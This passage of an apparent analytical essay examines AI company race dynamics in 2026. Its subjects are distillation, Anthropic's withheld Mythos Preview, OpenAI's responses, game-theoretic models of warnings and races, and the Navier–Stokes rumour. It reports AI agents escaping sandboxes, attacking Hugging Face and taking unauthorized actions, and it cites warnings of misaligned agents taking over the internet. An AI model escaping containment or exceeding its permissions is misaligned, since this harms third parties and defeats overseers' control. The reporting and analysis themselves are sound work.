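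US companies say their Chinese rivals are reacting to them more directly, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. DeepSeek later told reviewers for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI, though the web pages in V3's training data would have included some AI-written text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on such data.

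If the accusations are true, part of the Chinese companies' progress would have come later if US companies had not released their models. A US developer that speeds up because of K3 is then responding partly to its own earlier work. This supports the worry that releasing a model accelerates rivals, though here they speed up by copying the model rather than out of fear.

Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying explains everything. A model that imitates another learns only what to do in situations the original encountered, not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one in a 100-step task is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Distillation may therefore improve scores on short tests more than the ability to finish long tasks, and make a company look closer to its rivals than it is. But K3 came second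 to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, which is hard to explain by imitation alone.

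## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead offered the model to organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. Rivals therefore learned of the new capability, but most of them could not buy the model, test it or train on its answers.

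### A warning with test scores attached

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had already fixed both. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

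Anthropic launched the repair effort, Project Glasswing, with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview. It promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers.

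A release can take customers from a rival within weeks, as the OpenRouter figures show, and it gives the rival something to copy. Anthropic largely avoided both effects by withholding Mythos. But rivals still learned that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had one, which might be enough to make them hurry.

DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* lists a score of 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a security test on which Anthropic's previous best model had scored 66.6 percent. It also lists results Anthropic published on tests that had little to do with security, including 93.9 percent on a programming test and 97.6 percent on the problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

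Some of this information was public before 7 April. The Information (2026) reported on 1 April that Anthropic had accidentally published a blog post with details of Mythos the week before. Google, a competitor and a Glasswing partner, could also try the model for itself.

### What OpenAI did

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) quotes Sam Altman describing Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing". Altman made the remark in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, the 21 April episode of the Core Memory podcast.

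OpenAI had taken the danger seriously for months. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach a "high" level of hacking ability, the second-highest level in its safety rules, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot programme, begun on 5 February 2026, in which its models would refuse fewer requests from security workers who proved their identity. OpenAI predicted then that several companies would soon offer models with strong hacking skills.

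After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI took four steps that might look like replies.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence of an earlier plan | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Trusted access for thousands of people, and GPT-5.4-Cyber | The programme dated from February, and OpenAI was finalising a security product by 9 April | Wider access |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI had finished the first stage of training by late March | More capability |
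| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a limited group | On 14 April OpenAI wrote that it was adapting its models for security work | Wider access |
| 22 June | Improved GPT-5.5-Cyber | None made public | More capability in security |

OpenAI's first step came only a week after Anthropic's announcement. On 9 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the product as nearly ready, so OpenAI had probably begun work on it before the announcement, though it could have sped up the final stage. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described the expansion as preparation for stronger models that the company would release over the next few months.

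Mythos may have had more influence on how OpenAI presented the programme. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Both remarks would make sense as responses to Anthropic, which had just chosen about 50 organisations to help.

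The timing of GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, is the easiest to establish. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarises a late March memo in which Altman told employees to expect the model in "a few weeks". OpenAI was closing its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for it. The model came out about four weeks later, as the memo had implied. OpenAI had certainly been reacting to Anthropic, but to its sales rather than to Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that executives had called Anthropic's success with business customers a "code red" and changed the company's strategy because of it.

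GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, a difference far too small to rank them. Mythos kept a lead in other areas, and in R&D World's comparison of published results, a version of GPT-5.5 clearly beat it on only one benchmark.

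Anthropic had expected competitors to need between six and eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking skills. OpenAI did so in 16 days with GPT-5.5. Because OpenAI had trained the model before the announcement, that speed is not evidence of how strongly it reacted. Anthropic had underestimated a rival that was developing similar skills in parallel.

The June update to GPT-5.5-Cyber is the best candidate for a real reaction. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) had described the first version as more permissive but not meant to be much more capable. The new version scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), slightly above Mythos Preview's 83.1. Eleven weeks is long enough to improve a finished model at one kind of task, but OpenAI has not disclosed when it started work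 on the update, and it already had a programme for security models before Mythos.

Google may have been speeding up too. The newsletter Natural20 describes a team Google formed to improve its coding models, and a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff to "urgently bridge the gap". The quoted passages are about AI agents in general, so they are poor evidence that Google was responding to Mythos.

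Ding concluded in November that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule. The most useful evidence since the announcement is an October reply to a critic, in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available only in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months.

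Amodei's dates support the claim that Anthropic gave up sales, because OpenAI could offer GPT-5.5 to everyone for weeks while Mythos stayed restricted. The dates don't show what OpenAI would have done otherwise. The delay was also not entirely Anthropic's choice. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Axios, the White House was urging the company by the end of April not to give more organisations access.

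### Why a rival might speed up after a warning

In Ding's model, a truthful warning can make a rival go faster, even if the warning doesn't describe how good the sender's technology is. If a laboratory finds and publishes verifiable evidence of a danger, defenders fix the problem, and a competitor wonders how advanced the laboratory must be to have found it. The competitor then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by bringing a training run forward.

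Two probabilities decide what happens. The first, q, is the chance that a laboratory with evidence of a danger is also advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but its rival could still catch up. The second, u, is how likely this must be before accelerating is worthwhile for the rival:

u = (cost of accelerating + extra risk from the danger − V_L) / (V_H − V_L)

V_H is what the rival gains by accelerating if the sender is advanced, and V_L is what it gains if the sender is not. In Ding's numerical example, these are 10 and 0. Accelerating reduces the rival's payoff by 3, and a confirmed danger reduces it by another 3 because the rival could also suffer in an accident. So u is 0.6.

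Before any warning, the rival thinks there is a 22 percent chance that the other laboratory is advanced. Accelerating would have an expected gain of 2.2, a cost of 3, and an average extra risk of 0.6, so the rival keeps to its planned pace. Ding sets q at 0.7. If the rival learned of a danger from a randomly chosen laboratory, it would expect to gain 7 and lose 6, so it would accelerate.

The rival therefore pursues with some probability whenever q is greater than u. If q is lower than u, the warning scares the rival more than the possible lead attracts it, so the rival doesn't accelerate.

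But laboratories choose whether to warn, and those with the most to lose keep quiet more often. In the example, an advanced laboratory loses 3 from pursuit and a less advanced one loses only 1. Each gains 4 from warning, through safer software and any outside reward. Each also loses something in checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers, and this loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

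Suppose the rival always accelerated after a warning. An advanced laboratory would warn only if its cost was below 1, and a less advanced one only if its cost was below 3. Only about 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, too few to make accelerating worthwhile. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would want to accelerate.

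The two sides balance when a warning triggers pursuit with a probability of 60.6 percent. Advanced laboratories then report 18 percent of the dangers they find and the others 28 percent, so that exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced ones. A laboratory whose cost is 3 will warn if it is behind and stay silent if it is ahead, although the danger is the same. (The rival doesn't have to toss a coin. If outsiders can't see how much spare computing power it has, its choice will look random to them, and Ding finds much the same pattern in a version built that way.)

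### Does the warning still make people safer?

In the example, defenders who act on a warning cut the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that accelerates raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce overall risk as long as the probability that the rival accelerates is below 75 percent, as it is when the return is 4. If a larger reward raises the return to 7, laboratories report many more dangers, but the rival always accelerates and overall risk rises.

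Ding also finds a case in which a voluntary warning must make an accident less likely on average. If a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of accidents, it will accept the drawbacks of warning only when it expects repairs to lower the risk more than pursuit raises it. This no longer holds if the laboratory also benefits from publicity, because it may then warn for the attention even if the warning raises the overall risk.

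Altman's complaint therefore has substance, because if Anthropic gained enough from the publicity, its willingness to give the warning would no longer be evidence that the warning reduced risk. But Anthropic also offered $100 million of free use and delayed general sales for months, which would be expensive as advertising. It probably gained both safety and publicity, and nobody outside the company can say whether it would have made the announcement without the publicity.

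### Warning defenders in private

Laboratories could also warn defenders through a channel that the rival cannot see. Ding assumes that this channel would reach fewer defenders, so the return falls from 4 to 3.75. With both channels available, the probability of pursuit after a public warning falls from 60.6 to 8.3 percent.

The new figure follows from an advanced laboratory's choice between reporting privately and publicly. Reporting privately lowers its payoff by 0.25, and reporting publicly lowers it by 3 times the probability of pursuit. The laboratory is indifferent when that probability is 0.25/3, or 8.3 percent. Pursuit doesn't disappear, because if it did, every advanced laboratory would go public to reach more defenders, and the rival would have a reason to accelerate again. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose the private channel. Both kinds of laboratory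 report more dangers than before, and the overall reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

These numbers are illustrative, and the 8.3 percent depends heavily on how good the private channel is. If using it lowered a laboratory's payoff by 1 instead of 0.25, the probability of pursuit would be 33 percent. If it lowered the payoff by more than about 1.8, no laboratory would use it and the probability would stay at 60.6 percent.

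Anthropic in effect began with a private channel, since some partners used Mythos for several weeks before the announcement. It could hardly have kept the whole project private, because more than 50 organisations had access, including a direct competitor, and Anthropic itself had leaked the model's existence in March. A confidential report to a government agency or a small group of software maintainers would have been closer to Ding's assumption, but it might have led to far fewer software repairs.

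### Where Mythos differs from the model

The largest difference from Ding's model is that Anthropic published its benchmark results, whereas the rival in the model has to guess whether the sender is advanced. With Ding's numbers, a rival that knows the sender is advanced gains 10 by accelerating and loses 6, so it always accelerates. The 60.6 percent figure therefore cannot be an estimate of how likely OpenAI was to respond to Mythos.

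Anthropic could have alerted defenders without publishing a mathematics score, but it had some reasons to publish. Its 245-page report on the model also covered safety, partners needed to know what the model could do, and part of the news had already leaked.

Even a bare warning would have revealed a good deal about the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the danger came from general improvements, with no special training in hacking. Anthropic likewise attributed it to the model's skill at coding and reasoning. A competitor who heard only about the software flaws could therefore have guessed that the model was strong at much else, which means a high q. But the flaws are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because researchers at the security company AISLE found that widely available models could already detect some of them.

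Ding's prediction about silence is hard to test. Anthropic was probably ahead and gave a warning, which the model allows but predicts will happen less often. Counting published warnings can't test the prediction, because the count leaves out laboratories that kept quiet. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential test records that an oversight body would hold.

The model also assumes that the rival could move faster than it had planned. By April OpenAI had already given up Sora, partly to free computing power for GPT-5.5. A company that is already using all the chips and engineers it can get may be very worried about a competitor and still be unable to speed up. Its reaction coefficient would look like zero until it could get more. Ding's evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress comes from a different episode, in which it started a mathematics project within days of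 hearing a rumour.

### When a rival gives up

News of a competitor's lead can also slow a company down. Ding's result depends on the rival still having a good chance to catch up, which makes accelerating worth more when the sender is advanced. If the lead is too large to overcome, V_H is smaller than V_L and the effect reverses. Advanced laboratories then want to announce their progress because the news discourages competitors, an effect that also appears in some other models of research races.

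Suppose a market is worth 20 to whoever wins it. Against a competitor that is slightly ahead, accelerating might raise a company's chance of winning from 30 to 80 percent, which is worth 10. Against one that is far ahead, the same effort might raise it from 2 to 7 percent, which is worth 1. If accelerating costs 3, the company should do it in the first case but not in the second. Admiral Fisher may have hoped to discourage rivals in this way when he built *Dreadnought* so quickly.

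A follower is most likely to be discouraged when the winner keeps nearly everything and the follower cannot catch up. Neither has been true of AI companies so far. Leading models on OpenRouter lose their share of revenue so quickly that a late entrant can still earn a great deal. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself very rapidly might think the next lead will be permanent, but a company that believes this might also take more risks to avoid coming second.

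Anthropic's estimate that others were six to eighteen months behind could have discouraged a competitor that believed it. OpenAI had little reason to believe it, because GPT-5.5 was almost finished.

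## The rumour behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, September 2026

On 1 September 2026, people at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. OpenAI had an unreleased model attempt all the unsolved problems, and four days later it had solved one. The mathematicians behind the rumour had not actually solved any of them.

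Companies seldom explain why they acted just after a competitor's news, but Sam Altman said that OpenAI had heard rumours about Anthropic's models solving such a problem and "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

### What OpenAI heard, and what was true

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of a fluid. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. The Euler equations are a simpler version for a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Viscosity tends to smooth motion out, so a blow-up is harder to produce in Navier–Stokes. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*,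 the Spanish mathematician Diego Córdoba said that ten years ago nobody believed a blow-up was possible in Navier–Stokes, though many believed one was possible in Euler.

Mathematicians study both sets of equations with and without "forcing", an outside push on the fluid. The prize rules allow forcing as long as it is smooth, with no jumps or kinks.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They made their breakthrough on 15 August, and a week later they had a version verified in the proof-checking language Lean. They were still writing a readable version when others heard about the result. They also had an unchecked proof for an easier problem related to Navier–Stokes, according to Quanta Magazine.

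So the rumour was wrong about how many prize problems had been solved, and OpenAI was wrong to conclude that Navier–Stokes was among them. It was also unclear whose work this was. Buckmaster calls it a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with the pair, says they admitted using internal Anthropic models, and that Alpöge's posts on X had made the project look at least partly like Anthropic's. The pair had also used Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, throughout, so some of the progress that alarmed OpenAI, or at least made it curious, came from its own product.

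The rumour was easy to believe because Alpöge had used an Anthropic model earlier in the year to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*).

OpenAI believed the rumour until it had finished its own work. By Buckmaster's account, he emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to say that people seemed confused about which problem he and Alpöge had solved, but he did not say which it was. The mathematician replied that details would help to "avoid competing". On 6 September, once it had a checked proof, OpenAI contacted the pair to propose announcing their results together. Only then did it learn that they had solved the Euler problem, which Bubeck says surprised him.

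Historians needed archives to establish what the Admiralty believed about German shipyards in 1909. In this case, OpenAI's belief and the date it was corrected were public within a week, though mostly through statements by people with reputations to defend. The best evidence that OpenAI's mistake was sincere is that it offered to recognise the pair's priority on a theorem they had not proved.

### Eighty-eight hours

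OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran many copies of its new model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Two of the official problem's four versions ask for a proof that the fluid stays smooth, and the other two ask for a proof that it can blow up. OpenAI gave the opposite versions to separate groups.

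OpenAI also tried some easier problems, including the Euler equations without force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its best chance. It moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler proof, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. From time to time it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

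On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 agents finished a proof that a fluid initially at rest can blow up when pushed by a smooth force. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

Both of OpenAI's results go beyond what the pair had. In its Euler proof the fluid blows up without an external force, and in its Navier–Stokes proof it blows up despite viscosity. In Richardson's terms, OpenAI's estimate of its rival's capability, y, had jumped while the actual capability had not, and OpenAI's own capability, x, then rose almost to the imagined level. American planners in 1961 also built a real force partly in response to an imaginary one, but they needed years, whereas OpenAI already had its model and could redirect it in an afternoon.

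The escalation was modest by industry standards. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At a news conference reported in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, they said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. Both figures are far below the cost of a frontier training run. The rumour led OpenAI to use more computing power on mathematics but not to train a model, so it did not make OpenAI's systems more capable. OpenAI says it kept the monitoring and isolation it uses for all tests of frontier models.

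### The new model

OpenAI gives another reason for the effort besides the rumour. Since 28 August it had been training a model that did better on its benchmarks, including those in mathematics, than anything it had seen. A company with such a model would want to try it on famous open problems whatever others were doing. An earlier internal model had solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

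The rumour seems to explain the date, 1 September, and the choice of the Millennium problems as targets. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), said of the list that "we didn't expect it to solve any", and without some prompting a company may not spend much on problems it expects to fail at. But OpenAI decided to put thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes after its own success with the Euler result, which owed nothing to a competitor. The proof also depended on the model, and if the same rumour had arrived in July, OpenAI might have tried just as hard and failed.

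Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably have solved the problem anyway, some weeks later. Running a hundred agents for two days is a cheap way to test a new model, and Navier–Stokes was the obvious next step once the Euler problem had been solved. This is a guess, but it has better evidence behind it than most guesses about what an AI company would otherwise have done, because OpenAI has published the order of events.

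A rumour can also help a competitor with the work itself. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned of the pair's approach as well as their success. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was using a smooth force to attack the prize problem. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI solved Euler by quite different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck denies that the pair's work influenced OpenAI's.

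Both efforts drew on the same published research, which is an innocent explanation for their resemblance. Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method over several years and published it, and Alpöge and Buckmaster started from their work too. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's paper cites this research and follows a closely related strategy. The two versions of the prize problem that ask for a blow-up also allow a force, so anyone who tried all four versions would have tried forcing.

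OpenAI's account does not settle whether the method leaked, because it does not give the time of each prompt. The company also thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. If the method did leak in either way, the episode was partly a case of copying, and the false belief about a rival would explain less of the outcome.

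The pair then reacted to OpenAI by publishing early. They had meant to spend weeks on the presentation, but once they knew that their progress had leaked, they released their work late on 7 September, within seven days of the rumour and about twelve hours before OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, calling it "AI slop". Lean had already checked that the proof was correct, so they gave up only readability, but this is still a clear example of competitors finishing work less carefully because of each other.

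Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares the case to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for somebody to find it with agents. Hearing that a problem has a solution used to do little to help anyone who didn't have years to search for it. If a company can pay a few million dollars for the search, a rumour becomes worth acting on even when it is probably false.

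### What happens when rivals know where they stand

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, better information usually makes things worse, so it may not have prevented what happened here.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

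Since dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, a large μ means that skill matters much more than recklessness.

The model has three variants, which differ in what the teams know. For two teams at full enmity, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
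| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each have an even chance of winning. When μ is 1, giving up 0.01 of safety raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01. This raises its expected payoff by 0.01 times s, because a win has value only if the AI works. The reduced safety also lowers the expected payoff by 0.01 times 0.5, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.5.

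A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and plays safe if it is strong. The stronger team still wins, so the outcome is dangerous only if both teams are weak. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ² as μ grows.

When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can expect to gain at most that much. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore gives up when s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is big enough. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) will accept a 70 percent chance of disaster to stay ahead. As μ grows, the chance that two teams are this close falls only in proportion to 1/μ, so the last column of the table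 falls slowly.

Even in this model, the rule does not hold when the teams dislike each other less and skill counts for little. Knowing each other's capability is then safer than knowing only one's own. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if they are private. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. Their teams choose only once, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where secrecy weakens restraint.

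### Whether a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. They keep most of the earlier set-up, with two states in place of the teams, but make the probability that state i beats state j

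e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where k is capability minus safety, the e here is the usual mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive the race is. If m is zero, the race is a lottery. As m grows, the result approaches that of the earlier model.

Public information is then more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In their main simulation, it becomes more dangerous at an m of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that, openness is safer because states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are level gain too little from cutting corners. If capabilities are secret, a weak state still gambles on its rival being weak too. As in the earlier model, states are never worse off for knowing nothing at all, whatever the value of m, but any AI company with a set of benchmarks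 knows more than that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work is dangerous. Each competitor then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. At full enmity and with no information, states choose half as much safety when the winner and the loser contribute equally to the danger as when only the winner does. The equal case is closer to the position of AI companies, which all run powerful models whether or not they are first.

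Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. They cite the American missile buildup as a case of a state taking risks because it thought it was far behind. But the model is about making a technology less safely, and the United States responded to the missile gap mainly by planning more missiles.

### How well the models fit the rumour

In both models, the prize goes to whoever finishes first. According to the rumour, somebody else already had, which would leave a team in either model with nothing to compete for. OpenAI started anyway. It could still have hoped to publish before its rival or to solve one of the remaining problems. But it offered to let the pair go first and chose not to claim the million dollars, which suggests that it mostly wanted to know, and to show, that its model was as good as Anthropic's, something a company can still want after losing a particular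 race.

The models also fix who takes part and how much each competitor can spend. Emery-Xu and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a competitor's best choice may be to stay out. The limitation is serious here because the rumour's main effect was to make OpenAI take part. In both models, competitors can choose only their level of safety, which did not visibly change in this case.

Decisiveness fits better, as long as it can change during a race. On 1 September nobody at OpenAI knew whether effort on these problems would lead anywhere, so decisiveness (m) was low. The Euler proof removed much of the doubt, and the company assigned many more agents. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the same pattern, on a much larger scale, in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries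 were still publishing their results. After the estimates narrowed, American spending on the project rose to 0.4 percent of national income.

The largest mismatch is that competitors in these models may know more or less about each other, but they never receive false information. If two bitter rivals have public capabilities and the leader is 0.6 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader overestimates its rival by 0.4, it sees a lead of only 0.2 and lowers its safety level to 0.2. This raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent, even though the leader would have won without the cut. If it instead underestimates its rival and believes it is 0.8 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a follower who knows the truth can overtake it by cutting its own to just under 0.2.

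OpenAI resembles the leader who overestimates its rival, since its model surpassed the pair's result within days. The United States in the Second World War also resembles this leader. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into nuclear weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

An accurate report might not have slowed OpenAI, though. As of 1 September, two mathematicians, one of them at Anthropic, had just proved that solutions of the forced Euler equations can blow up, using a method that might extend to Navier–Stokes, but they had not yet extended it. For a company with an untried model and thousands of idle agents, learning this could have been a stronger reason to hurry than hearing that the problem was already solved.

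## Slowdowns announced in autumn 2026

In Richardson's equations, restraint spreads in the same way as arming. If both countries in the earlier example have settled at 20, and X then cuts its arms to 16 and stays there, Y has less to react to and gradually cuts its own to 18. An AI company that slows down should likewise put somewhat less pressure on its competitors.

Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, thought the Cold War contradicted the prediction that restraint by one side leads to restraint by the other. In the shortened form people usually quote, he said that when the Americans built, the Soviets built, and when the Americans cut, the Soviets still built. In the equations, that would mean a Soviet reaction coefficient of zero. That overstates the case, since the United States was still adding warheads during its supposed restraint. Between August and November 2026,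 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had held back training, but their announcements can be used to test the prediction only if the companies really slowed down.

A short pause is also a poor test because the predicted response is small. If the coefficients are per year and X stays at 16 for only six weeks, Y falls from 20 to about 19.8.

### What the companies announced

| Date in 2026 | Step | Stated reason | Response to a rival? |
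|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and holds back its largest planned run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a new model's hacking skills | No |
| 1 September | Anthropic discloses pauses in some training environments | Its own models' unauthorised actions | No |
| By 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing, and Altman and Musk back him | AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack | Partly, to OpenAI's accident |
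| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | An agent's escape from a test environment | No |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has moved its next model's pretraining from November to January | Security and alignment work | No |

In July, 1,171 people who worked at frontier AI companies had already urged the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

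The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the pause: early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules call "critical".

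刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the pause applied only to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The headlines had suggested a broader pause. Some of the work had already resumed by the time OpenAI announced the pause, and Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the delay would affect later ones. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. This added computing demand will continue after the pause, and in Richardson's terms it raises OpenAI's fatigue coefficient.

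Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents the August pause as a concession to competitors, but none of OpenAI's stated reasons concerned a competitor's plans. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. It told Axios that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features.

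### Amodei's call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that, judging from the Hugging Face attack, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps by taking over the internet within six to twelve months. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the accident had been its own.

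This was a reaction to a rival's accident rather than its strength, and it pushed towards caution. Richardson's equations have no term for this kind of reaction. A navy that saw a rival's new battleship explode in harbour might inspect its own ammunition stores before starting to build another ship, whatever the state of the race.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help with this step because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

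Altman and Elon Musk had backed the call by 12 September, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The day before, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, summarised a report that Altman had discussed a voluntary joint pause with his staff and had thought rivals might be hard to persuade. OpenAI was still competing hard earlier that month, when it assigned thousands of agents to the Navier–Stokes problem after a rumour about a competitor.

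### OpenAI stops again

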